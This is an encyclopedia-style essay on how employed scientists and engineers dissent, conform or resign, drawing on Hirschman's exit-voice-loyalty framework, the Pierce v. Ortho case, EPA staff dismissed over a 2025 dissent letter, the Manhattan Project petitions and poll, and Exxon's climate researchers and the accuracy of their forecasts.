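# Dissent and conformity among scientists and engineers employed in hazardous industries, from the Manhattan Project to AI developers

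## Why employed experts speak up, stay silent or leave

Employed experts dissent when, as scientists, engineers or doctors, they say that they disagree with a decision or strategy of the organisation that employs them. Their dissent matters most in industries whose products can kill people, because the staff who design and test a product often learn of its dangers before any regulator, customer or journalist does. To raise those dangers, they would have to question the plans of the organisation that pays their salaries. Scientists on the atomic bomb project of the Second World War were in this position. Experts at oil and tobacco companies, drug makers, aircraft manufacturers and the American space programme were later in the same position, as are those at companies now developing artificial intelligence.

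Employees dissent when they state their disagreement, either inside the organisation, in a meeting or a memo, or outside it, to a regulator or a newspaper. They conform when they agree, or stay silent and are taken to agree, at least partly because of their position as employees. An engineer who studies the test results and concludes from them alone that management is right has not conformed. The two kinds of agreement look identical from outside, so a unanimous technical staff is weaker evidence of safety than it appears to be.

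A whistleblower is a present or former member of an organisation who reports its wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees § 2302*, a federal employee's report can qualify for protection even if the employee told only a supervisor, not the press, and even if the report was spoken, made off duty or made from a bad motive. The same section forbids managers to retaliate, which means harming an employee because of what the employee reported. The obvious forms of retaliation are dismissal, demotion, lost pay and lawsuits. The statutory list also includes transfers, performance reviews and orders to undergo psychiatric testing, and it covers threats as well as acts. A company engineer cannot rely on this law, which covers federal agencies, but the list gives a fair idea of the many ways an employer can punish a report.

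### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for a worried employee's choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When an organisation gets worse, the people who deal with it can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, affects which they choose. A loyal member puts off leaving when things first go wrong and, unless the loyalty is blind, tries harder to put things right once the decline has gone far enough.

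Suppose an engineer at a passenger lift company calculates that a new brake is likely to overheat if a fully loaded lift stops thirty times in an hour, as it might in a busy office block. Her manager wants to start selling the lift in the spring. In Hirschman's terms, she uses voice if she writes a memo asking for a heat test, or takes her figures to the chief engineer when the manager ignores them. She uses exit if she finds another job. Loyalty might keep her at the firm despite the dispute, and might also be why she writes the memo, since she does not want her company's name on a lift that falls. She could also sign the drawing and say nothing. Hirschman's title, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, does not name this option, though he later agreed with critics that passivity and acquiescence have historically been more common than either leaving or protesting.

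The theory needs some adjustment to fit the lift engineer. According to *Employee Voice Before Hirschman*, a history of the subject, Hirschman's formal theory dealt with people only as consumers, and Richard Freeman and James Medoff took it further in 1984. A customer who dislikes a washing powder buys another, and when thousands do so the firm sees it in the sales figures. Hirschman (1980), in an essay also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, recalled that he had thought people generally lost nothing by exit unless they felt loyalty, while voice typically took time, effort and perhaps money. But if the lift engineer leaves, she gives up a salary and perhaps a pension or shares, and in a small industry the next job may be hard to find.

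The firm also learns very little from her exit. One resignation does not reduce sales, and the firm can hire a replacement who has never seen the calculation. If she leaves quietly, the brake still goes on sale, and the firm has one fewer employee who doubts it. A resignation is therefore most likely to affect the decision when the employee also speaks up, either by threatening to resign beforehand or by explaining publicly afterwards why she left.

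An engineer who speaks up bears the burden herself, while most of the benefit goes to strangers who ride in the lift. Let *p* be the chance that speaking changes the decision, *B* the value she puts on the change, and *C* the burden she expects speaking to bring her. If she is purely calculating, she speaks only when *p* × *B* is greater than *C*. Legal protection lowers *C*, and being able to report to someone outside the management line who has power to stop the project raises *p*. These are two of the conditions that can make dissent possible and effective. Only evidence can show how large *C* is, including how often retaliation follows. The calculation can also mislead. Hirschman came to think that people had underrated voice, or speaking up, partly because its burden can turn into a benefit. This may be true of an engineer who would be ashamed of having kept quiet, because for her the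 burden comes from silence.

### Disagreeing about the hazard and disagreeing about what to do

The memo about the brake is an instance of factual dissent, which is disagreement about whether a hazard exists or how large it is. Someone can test the claim by putting the brake on a rig, stopping it thirty times and measuring the temperature. Suppose the test shows a small risk, one failure in ten million trips, and everybody accepts the number. Management decides to sell, but the engineer thinks the firm should wait for a better brake. This is strategic dissent, which is disagreement about what the organisation should do given the hazard. Testing can't settle it, because the answer depends on how much delay a given amount of safety is worth, and managers have the right to decide that even if the engineer is correct about the brake.

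In 1975, Grace Pierce directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical, an American company. She was the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid treatment for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The proposed formula contained saccharin, whose safety was then in dispute. According to the Supreme Court of New Jersey's account in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the whole team at first agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States. A version with less saccharin might have taken about three months to develop. Then, apparently on a directive from the marketing division, everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the original formula. She objected in a memo to the team and again in a meeting with her superior, Samuel Pasquale, who took her off the project. She resigned in June, believing that the company was about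 to demote her, and sued.

Pierce was an employee at will, so Ortho could ordinarily dismiss her for any reason or none. The judges used her case to give at-will employees in New Jersey the right to sue over a dismissal "contrary to a clear mandate of public policy", which might come from a statute, a regulation, a judicial decision or, sometimes, a professional code of ethics. But they ruled against Pierce without a trial. She had never claimed that saccharin was harmful. When a lawyer asked her under oath whether using it was unsafe, she answered that she did not know and that the question was controversial. Her own lawyer told the court that she would not bring expert testimony of danger. The judges therefore saw only "a difference in medical opinions", and they foresaw chaos if any doctor could decide by conscience whether a research project continued. They added that nobody was yet at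 risk, because Ortho could not test the drug on patients without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration.

Justice Pashman dissented. Codes such as the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's rules for research on human subjects, already told doctors to avoid experiments whose risks outweighed the benefits, and he thought Pierce should have had the chance to prove at trial that she had lost her job for obeying them. The central question is whether a professional's own judgement that a risk is unnecessary should carry legal weight before anyone has shown harm. The majority had a point, since a researcher who can halt a project because its safety is debatable holds a veto over equally qualified colleagues. But their rule gives the least protection to specialists who object early, when the evidence is incomplete and changing course would cause little delay, perhaps three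 months in Ortho's case.

Courts do not always protect dissenters whose objections are factual rather than strategic. The Supreme Court of New Jersey also discussed *Geary v. United States Steel*, a 1974 Pennsylvania case about a salesman whom the company fired after he told management that a new product was defective and dangerous. His warning was factual, but he lost because the judges saw only a dispute over the product's merits, raised by a man without the qualifications to make technical judgements. Factual dissenters still have a modest advantage, because their claims can be tested, and if a test supports them the employer has a harder time dismissing them as opinion.

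U.S. federal law distinguishes disagreement with a policy from disclosure of wrongdoing or danger. A civil servant's complaint about a policy decision within the agency's lawful discretion is protected only if the employee reasonably believes that it reveals lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, an abuse of authority or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could reach the same conclusion. A civil servant who thinks a policy is reckless therefore has good reason to present the objection as a claim about a particular danger. It is hard to show that a distant or diffuse danger is "specific".

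Strategic dissent can lead to punishment even when hundreds of people join in. In June 2025, nearly 300 employees of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) signed a "Declaration of Dissent" accusing the Trump administration of "recklessly undermining" the agency's mission. Bogardus (2026) reported in *Senate Democrats demand EPA rehire dissent letter signers* that the agency placed close to 150 signers on leave and investigated them. Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (2025) reported that the agency dismissed around 15 people that October, purportedly because they held public-facing roles. An EPA spokesperson, quoted in E&E News' *Zeldin disciplined EPA dissenters after ethics office found no ‘concern’*, cited a "zero-tolerance policy" for career staff who unlawfully undermine the administration. A lawyer from a group representing six of the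 dismissed employees replied that they had exercised a constitutional right to dissent, in their personal capacity, on a matter of public concern.

Seven former employees have since sued to get their jobs back. They allege that the agency picked them because they had fewer civil service protections than other signers, not because they had done anything wrong (Wagner, 2026, *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*). The First Amendment restrains the government, including as an employer, but the staff of a private company cannot invoke it against the company.

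### How a staff comes to agree

Everyone on Ortho's team except Pierce changed position, although the formula stayed the same. Her colleagues may have had a respectable reason, such as a belief that the regulator would catch any problem before a patient took the drug. Or they may have conformed, and a court record cannot show which.

Staff can come to agree with their employer, or appear to, in four ways. First, a company tends to hire people who like its plans, and doubters are more likely to leave, which makes the remaining staff slightly more unanimous each time. Second, newcomers learn from colleagues which risks are considered normal and which worries sound naive. Third, a contract or a manager's visible disapproval may limit what employees say. Fourth, people whose pay and reputation depend on a product have a reason to believe it is safe, whether or not it is. If only the limits on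 speech are keeping employees quiet, they still have doubts in private, and a new rule or manager may bring those doubts out. The other three can produce sincere agreement, so an employer may hear no objections even after inviting them in good faith.

### Comparing the cases, and the ones nobody hears about

We can compare a physicist of 1945 with an aircraft engineer or an AI researcher by asking five questions: what the experts knew at the time, what they said and to whom, what the employer did, what happened to the person who spoke, and whether the decision changed. The last two need separate answers, because a company may treat a dissenter kindly but ignore her warning, or fire her and quietly fix the problem she reported.

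The surviving record is lopsided, however, because much of what outsiders know about arguments inside companies comes from inquiries, trials and investigative reporting, which usually begin after something has gone wrong. In a hypothetical industry of a hundred lift companies, one engineer at each company doubts a brake, and twenty of the engineers are right. Managers listen to fifteen of the twenty and redesign the brakes, which prevents accidents. They overrule the other five, whose lifts fall, and each of the five inquiries finds a memo from the engineer. The eighty mistaken engineers either persuade their firms to pay for a needless redesign or are overruled, and their lifts run safely for decades. Nobody investigates either outcome. A reader of the five inquiries would conclude that dissenting engineers are always right and that managers always ignore them, when in fact only a fifth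 of the engineers were right and managers listened to three-quarters of those.

Nobody knows what proportion of warnings are correct in any real industry, and the true figure may be much less flattering to managers. Pierce's dispute is on record without a disaster only because she sued and the judges made new law in her case. Most such disputes stay inside the company. Famous cases are good evidence of how a warning travelled and where it stopped, but they are poor evidence of how often warnings are correct, and they make the correct ones look more obvious than they were. After a lift has fallen, the engineer's memo seems clearly right, but when her manager received it, there may have been a dozen others on the desk about parts that never failed.

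## Manhattan Project scientists and the use of the atomic bomb, 1944–1946

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, under the command of an Army general, Leslie Groves. Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago worked out how to make plutonium in a reactor, and staff at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, produced material for the bombs. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the weapons. The Army already knew the bomb could kill people, so the scientists who objected disagreed mostly about strategy, including whether to drop the bomb and what to tell Japan beforehand. Many of them had joined because they feared Germany would get the bomb first, a reason that no longer applied by the end of 1944.

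### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist attached to the British team, arrived at Los Alamos early in 1944. That March, over dinner at the house of the team's leader, James Chadwick, he heard Groves remark that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Late in the year Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and he asked to go home. According to *Rotblat Account*, the intelligence chief then showed Chadwick a thick dossier that accused Rotblat of being a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could refute the dated conversations in it, and the officer conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The agreed story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

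In Hirschman's terms, Rotblat's departure was exit without voice, because his colleagues could not learn from it that he thought the project had lost its justification. When he asked scientists why they had stayed, most said they were curious to see whether the calculations would come true. Others thought the bomb would save American lives, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. Only this last group clearly conformed. Rotblat believed that the majority had no scruples and were content to let others decide.

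Rotblat published this account in 1985, and historians have since questioned parts of it. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reported an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that Rotblat was partly pushed out. Groves and the British were quarrelling over French scientists on the project, and Chadwick could ease the dispute by removing the non-British members of his team. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, called the departure "far more complicated" than Rotblat's version, "but no less noble". *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also notes that Rotblat's papers are inconsistent with parts of his story. Accounts of resignations in general call for similar caution, because people seldom resign for a single reason and the account usually comes from the person who resigned.

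### The Franck Report and its answer

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Chicago, had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take atomic energy seriously. In the spring of 1945 he took a memorandum about the bomb's dangers to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. Byrnes refused to pass it to President Truman, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

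Szilard and six colleagues then tried a formal report, which they finished on 11 June. Their chairman was James Franck, a Nobel laureate and a refugee from Germany. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics and might overcome the American head start in three or four years. It concluded that lasting safety would have to come from an international agreement, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for one. The committee proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the allied nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might use it against Japan afterwards, if those nations and the American public approved.

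The Franck Report also considered what the United States should do if no international agreement was possible. It recommended delaying the arms race for as long as possible while the American stockpile grew, and revealing nothing in the meantime. This reasoning counts against bombing a city, but also against a demonstration, which would start the race just as surely. The report's forecast of an arms race was good. The Soviet Union, helped by its spies, exploded its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the report.

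Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was out of town. He left it with an assistant, and according to the Nuclear Museum, it is uncertain whether Stimson ever read it. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, attached a note complaining that the report overlooked the lives the bomb would save. The report had weighed those lives and concluded that the loss of international confidence might matter more. An Army censor later inked out one sentence and changed a statement that the bomb was "a million times" more destructive than a rocket bomb to "a thousand times".

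The report was also late. On 1 June the Interim Committee, a small group advising Stimson on atomic policy, had already agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that historians believe Truman made up his mind the same day. Compton had told his senior staff that the committee existed, but apparently not what it was going to advise.

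Stimson's office sent the question to the committee's Scientific Panel, made up of Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. The panel answered on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). Its members fairly described both sides of the disagreement among their fellow scientists, and recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it. But they could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also disclaimed any special competence in political, social or military problems, though their advice concerned such a problem.

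The panel also addressed a different question from the one Franck's group had raised. Von Hippel and Yoshida (2017) point out in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the bomb's power, ahead of Hiroshima* that Franck's group wanted to show the bomb to America's allies in order to make arms control possible. The panel instead considered whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. Its members were also less united than their answer suggests. Compton later recalled that Lawrence had been reluctant and had needed persuading.

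### Szilard's petition, before and after

Szilard next wrote a petition to the President and asked colleagues to sign it. This was an early example of a joint statement by technical staff, a method that employees of AI companies used in 2026. He did not expect to succeed, but in his cover letter of July 4, 1945 (Szilard 1945), he argued that scientists should go on record against the bomb on moral grounds, however small their chance of influencing events. He wrote that Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though those Germans would have risked their lives and liberty, while the scientists risked only the displeasure of the people in charge.

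The 3 July version of *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945) was close to a call for prohibition. Its signers asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". If Japan rejected publicly announced terms, the United States would have to re-examine its position, but the signers promised nothing further. They called the bombs a means for "the ruthless annihilation of cities". They also noted that American aircraft were already using methods that the American public had condemned when Germany used them on English cities.

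Fifty-nine people signed the first version of Szilard's petition, and he rewrote it to attract more signatures. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, omits the phrase "ruthless annihilation" and the comparison with German bombing. Instead of an outright ban, it opposes atomic attack unless the United States has published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, has refused to surrender. Even then, Truman was to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard also added a passage warning that American cities would face sudden destruction if rival powers acquired the bomb, and saying that the country's lead gave it an "obligation of restraint".

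Szilard and 69 others, from the laboratory's assistant director to research assistants and a technician, signed the revised petition. The softer wording brought a net gain of only eleven names, and a president could now meet the petition's new condition, at least on paper, and still drop the bomb. Neither version includes a request for a demonstration, although later accounts often conflate the petition with the Franck Report.

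### What the Chicago poll measured

In the same month Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the Metallurgical Laboratory's director, to poll the staff. About 150 of some 250 scientists answered, by the count of Ptak (2008). Section chiefs showed the questions to some of the members of their groups, and each person put the number of a preferred option in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, gave Compton these totals:

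| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapon in the way militarily "most effective in bringing about prompt Japanese surrender at minimum human cost" to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| "Give a military demonstration in Japan", then a new chance to surrender "before full use of the weapon" | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
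| "Withhold military use of the weapons", but demonstrate them publicly in an experiment | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapons as secret as possible and "refrain from using them in this war" | 3 | 2% |

The ballot did not define "military demonstration in Japan", so nobody can now determine what the 69 people who voted for it meant. A voter might have pictured a blast over an empty forest. But Thorfin Hogness, who headed the laboratory's chemistry division, described another idea in the University of Chicago Magazine late in 1945. Scientists there had proposed a demonstration that was also an attack, in which the United States would bomb a target important to Japan's war effort while killing as few civilians as possible, then drop a second bomb if Japan did not surrender.

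About 85% of the scientists polled rejected simply using the bomb in the militarily most effective way, but only about 13% ruled out using it in the war altogether. The common claim that over 80% wanted only a demonstration is therefore wrong. It adds up the three options that contain the word "demonstration", which gives 124 votes, or 83%, but 108 of those people chose an option that allowed full use of the bomb if Japan still refused to surrender. The other 16 wanted a demonstration and no military use. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, reported that 61% favoured using the bomb in a military setting. He reached that figure by adding the 46% who chose a "military demonstration" to the 15% who chose the most effective military use, which treats the ambiguous phrase as an attack and leaves out the pause that came with it.

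### How the petition stopped short of Truman

Szilard's colleagues pressed him to send the petition through official channels, and he reluctantly gave it to Compton on 19 July. He had asked that the envelope be opened only by the person authorised to open the President's mail. Gest, who had signed a similar petition at Oak Ridge as a young chemist, went through the files decades later and traced the petition's route in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. Compton passed the papers to Nichols, who sent them to Groves on 25 July with a letter citing the poll as evidence that scientists generally supported the existing plans. Groves's office delivered them to Stimson's on 1 August, five days before the Army bombed Hiroshima. Truman was still away after the Potsdam conference in Germany, and Stimson's assistant put the petition in a secret file.

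An Army captain, Gordon Arneson, recorded the reasons for not forwarding the petition in a memorandum of May 1946. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question, that the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and that sending the petition on would serve "no useful purpose", particularly with the President abroad. Groves may have meant to delay it, but the delay can be explained without a plot. Everyone who handled the petition worked under someone who already supported using the bomb, and each could delay it by following the correct procedure slowly. Szilard later wrote a satirical story in which he is tried as a war criminal and offers the petition in his defence, and the prosecutor replies that he should have known better than to send it through Groves.

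### Why Chicago signed and Los Alamos did not

Chicago's scientists had finished most of their wartime work and had time to think. At Los Alamos the staff were racing to assemble the bombs, and the physicist Richard Feynman later admitted that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined. Workload cannot fully explain the difference, though. The Chicago physicist Eugene Wigner took the petition to Oak Ridge, where at least 67 people signed a version asking for the weapon to be "described and demonstrated" before unrestricted use. Army officers then stopped it from circulating, saying it hinted that a bomb was nearly ready.

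The petition reached Los Alamos through Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, who took it to Oppenheimer before showing it to anyone else. In *Seven Hours of Reminiscences* (1983), Teller recalled Oppenheimer telling him that scientists had no right to use their prestige to influence political decisions, and that the leaders in Washington were wise. Teller did not circulate the petition. He recalled feeling relieved at the time and regretful later, especially when he learned that Oppenheimer had himself just been advising Washington on how to use the bomb.

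Teller had testified against Oppenheimer in 1954, which gave him reasons to tell the story this way. His 1945 letter, *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (Teller, 1945), differs from that account. In it, he said that he was not convinced by Szilard's objections and that using the bomb in combat might even help persuade people that another war would be fatal. He argued that scientists had built the bomb by accident of profession and that this gave them no special voice in its use. He also sent Oppenheimer a copy, with a note saying he hoped it agreed with Oppenheimer's views. Teller may have been persuaded or may have been pleasing his director, and he may not have known which himself forty years later.

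Secrecy also limited dissent. Groves restricted each worker's knowledge to what the job required, so many employees did not know they were building a bomb and could not have signed a petition about it. The Army banned telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos. At Chicago, it ordered scientists to discuss questions about the bomb only in groups of two or three. Byers reports that they got around this order by booking a small room with a large anteroom, where everyone waiting for the meeting could talk. At Los Alamos, the chemist Lilli Hornig heard about the petition and liked the idea, but she thought the military had made its decision long before.

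### The case for overruling the scientists

Arneson had a point, because the government had heard the main arguments for restraint even though Truman never saw the petition. The Scientific Panel had reported the scientists' disagreement. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, sat on the Interim Committee and dissented from its advice to use the bomb without warning. He then went to the White House and told Truman that the naval blockade had made an invasion unnecessary. If a senior official with direct access to the President could not change the decision, a petition with seventy signatures probably would not have either. Truman later told his adviser Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided that it would not be enough.

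He may have been right about that. Von Hippel and Yoshida estimate that the fireball from a night explosion over Tokyo Bay would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness within about eight seconds. Few officials would have seen it, and no ruins would have remained to convince the others. A blast over a forest near Tokyo would have left felled and burnt trees across three kilometres, which may or may not have impressed Japan's leaders as much as the destruction of distant Hiroshima. Firebombing had killed some 90,000 people in Tokyo in March without forcing a surrender, and American commanders were preparing an invasion. Physicists had no special knowledge of how Japan's cabinet would react, and an elected president had the authority to decide.

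Szilard's petition concerned surrender terms, so the objections to a demonstration did not apply to it. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China published terms in the Potsdam Declaration, threatening "prompt and utter destruction", and the Japanese government declined to respond. Defenders of the bombing can argue that this met Szilard's condition. His supporters can reply that the terms were hardly detailed, since the declaration did not mention the atomic bomb or say whether Japan could keep its emperor. After the war the US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Japan would in all probability have surrendered before November without the bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Truman did not have that finding in July, and historians still dispute it. The scientists were right about the arms race, but it remains unknown whether they were right about Japan, and the officials who filed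 the petition away could not have known either.

### What happened to the signers

Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest* reports that on 4 July, the date of Szilard's covering letter, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser for help against Szilard, whom the FBI was already following. After the war Groves looked for evidence that Szilard had leaked secrets and found none. When Szilard tried to publish the petition, the Army reclassified it as secret. An officer explained, in a letter also stamped "Secret", that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The petition stayed classified for more than a decade. Szilard moved into biology, became a professor at Chicago and won the Atoms for Peace Award in 1959.

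Junior signers had less protection. The Army's file on Szilard's petition contains two lists that classify the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the documents, infers in his notes to the petition that officials used the lists for retaliation. That is plausible but unproven, since thousands of people left the project when the war ended. The Nuclear Museum reports that few signers went on to work on weapons. Many could not get security clearance and others did not want the work, but there is no count of how many were in each group.

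### Civilian control, and a late penalty

The scientists had more success in the autumn of 1945, when they opposed the May–Johnson bill, which Truman's administration backed. The bill would have let serving military officers run atomic energy and imposed up to ten years in prison for wilful breaches of security rules. Hogness attacked it as a plan to spy on researchers and keep them in "peonage". Scientists from the project, still under Army security rules, formed associations and issued public statements, in what Time's *International Heads Up* called a "gathering revolt". They also lobbied Congress and the press. The bill stalled, and Truman moved his support to a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put a civilian commission in charge.

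The scientists shared the credit for civilian control of atomic energy with their allies in Congress. They were also in a stronger position than in July 1945. The bomb was now public knowledge, so they could argue their case in newspapers. Congress had not yet decided how to control atomic energy, and its members did not answer to General Groves. Many scientists were also returning to universities, where their pay would not depend on the Army's approval. They were less successful in opposing secrecy, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept a broad class of atomic information secret by default.

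Oppenheimer, who had told Teller to trust Washington, later came under investigation partly for advice that the government had requested. In 1949 he chaired a committee of government advisers that opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1953 President Eisenhower ordered a review of his security clearance. Nichols, by then general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, signed the charges, which cited both Oppenheimer's past communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The commission withdrew his clearance in 1954. The US Secretary of Energy vacated that decision in 2022, fifty-five years after Oppenheimer's death.

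## Exxon's climate researchers, 1977–2003

Exxon, the American oil company that became ExxonMobil after merging with Mobil in 1999, let its climate researchers publish in scientific journals, whereas the Army had kept Szilard's petition secret for more than a decade. The researchers' forecasts were about as accurate as anyone's. From the late 1980s, however, Exxon's executives and lobbyists argued in public that the science was too uncertain to justify limits on fossil fuels, and few of the researchers publicly opposed them.

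### Black's warning and the research programme

In July 1977 James Black, a senior scientist in Exxon's research division, told the company's Management Committee that burning fossil fuels was most likely changing the climate. In 1978 he gave an updated version of the talk to a broader group of Exxon scientists and managers, according to Inside Climate News' *Exxon’s Own Research Confirmed Fossil Fuels’ Role in Global Warming Decades Ago*, part of a 2015 series based on internal documents. Outside researchers expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the planet by 2 to 3 °C, and the poles by as much as 10 °C. Black thought there were five to ten years left before hard decisions about energy might become critical.

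Exxon's managers responded by paying for research. Henry Shaw, who led the early work, wrote to Edward David, the head of the research division, that Exxon needed a credible team able to "carry bad news, if any, to the corporation". In August 1979 Exxon fitted instruments to a supertanker, the Esso Atlantic, to measure carbon dioxide in the air and water between the Gulf of Mexico and the Persian Gulf. Nobody knew how quickly the deep ocean absorbed the gas, and finding out would help Exxon estimate how long the oil business had before governments might force a move away from fossil fuels. Exxon budgeted more than $1 million for the tanker project over three years, while the research division spent about $300 million a year.

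In 1981 the company shifted its effort to computer models. Andrew Callegari, a mathematician from New York University, took over from Shaw. He worked with Brian Flannery, an astronomer from Harvard, and recruited a former colleague, the physicist Martin Hoffert, as a consultant. They used energy balance models, which calculate how much heat the Earth gains, loses and stores in its oceans as carbon dioxide rises, but do not simulate the weather in detail.

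The researchers disagreed openly with each other and with outsiders. In 1981 Werner Glass wrote an analysis for a senior vice president, predicting that the early effects of warming would be "well short of catastrophic". Roger Cohen, who directed Exxon's theoretical sciences laboratory, objected in a memo that this might be too reassuring. Because the climate responds to emissions with a delay of decades, he thought it "distinctly possible" that warming after 2030 would be catastrophic for a substantial fraction of the world's people. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Confirmed Global Warming Consensus in 1982 with In-House Climate Models* describes how the team rejected an estimate by Reginald Newell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that doubling carbon dioxide would cause less than about 1 °C of warming, although his figure would have been more useful to Exxon than its own.

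In September 1982 Cohen told Exxon's corporate science office that scientists agreed doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 3.0 ± 1.5 °C, and that Exxon's own models supported them. He warned that publishing the models' results might attract press attention because of what the company sold, but recommended it anyway as an "ethical responsibility". Exxon took his advice, and its researchers published at least three papers in 1983 and 1984.

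That November Marvin Glaser, an environmental affairs manager, sent 15 executives and managers a 43-page primer on the greenhouse effect, for use only within the company. It acknowledged that limiting the effect would require "major reductions in fossil fuel combustion", but argued that a major change in energy use would be premature given the uncertainties and the economic damage. An employee who accepted all of Cohen's figures could still have disagreed with Glaser about waiting, which would have been strategic dissent rather than the factual dissent in Cohen's memo to Glass.

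### Fewer researchers and a new public message

Exxon ended the tanker measurements in 1982, as it turned to modelling and cut research budgets. When oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s, it laid off many of its staff, including many who worked on climate. These cuts had a commercial cause and came before the public campaign, so they are weak evidence of a plan to silence anyone. But they left the company with fewer climate experts when its executives settled on a public message.

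In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that global warming had begun, and the United Nations set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the evidence. According to Supran and Oreskes's 2017 paper *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, by 1988–89 Exxon's communications plan included the aim to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. The company also helped found the Global Climate Coalition, a business group that lobbied against limits on emissions.

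Flannery, who had survived the job cuts, became one of the company's public sceptics. At the IPCC's final drafting session in 1990, he challenged both the panel's certainty about future warming and the emission cuts it proposed. *Exxon Sowed Doubt About Climate Science for Decades by Stressing Uncertainty* (Hasemyer and Cushman, 2015) cites an eyewitness account that none of the other scientists agreed with him. In 1997 Exxon's chairman, Lee Raymond, falsely told an oil industry congress in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than 20 years earlier. He also mocked climate models, although his staff had built and published some.

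### How accurate the forecasts were

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, *Science*, 2023) tested all 16 known temperature projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003, in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers. Twelve came from models that Exxon scientists had built or run, usually with academic partners, and the other four came from outside research that Exxon staff had reproduced.

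To score a projection's "skill", they compared its errors with those of a forecast of no temperature change at all:

skill = 1 − (typical error of the projection ÷ typical error of the no-change forecast)

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. If temperatures rose by 0.20 °C per decade and a scientist had forecast 0.15 °C, the errors would be a quarter as large as those of the no-change forecast, and the skill would be 75%. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and a score below zero means that the no-change forecast was more accurate.

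A forecaster can also get the temperature right by luck, for instance by overestimating future emissions and underestimating how strongly the climate responds to them. To allow for this, Supran and colleagues ran a second test that divided each projected temperature change (Δ*T*) by the projected change in the heating effect of human activity (Δ*F*, in watts per square metre). They multiplied the result by 3.7, the heating effect of doubled carbon dioxide:

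implied response = 3.7 × Δ*T* ÷ Δ*F*

Where a document gave only carbon dioxide levels, they calculated the change in radiative forcing, Δ*F*, as 5.35 times the natural logarithm of the later concentration divided by the initial one.

Exxon's projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04 °C of warming per decade, which matched independent academic and government projections within the uncertainty. One test compared the projections with observed temperatures over time, and a second also allowed for differences in heating. The average skill score was 67% on both tests. Projections from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run themselves averaged 72% on the first test and 75% on the second. Hansen's 1988 projections scored between 38% and 66% on the first. Ten of the 16 Exxon projections were statistically consistent with observations on the first test, and 12 were on the second. The earliest projection,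 from Black's 1977 slides, predicted too much warming and scored below zero.

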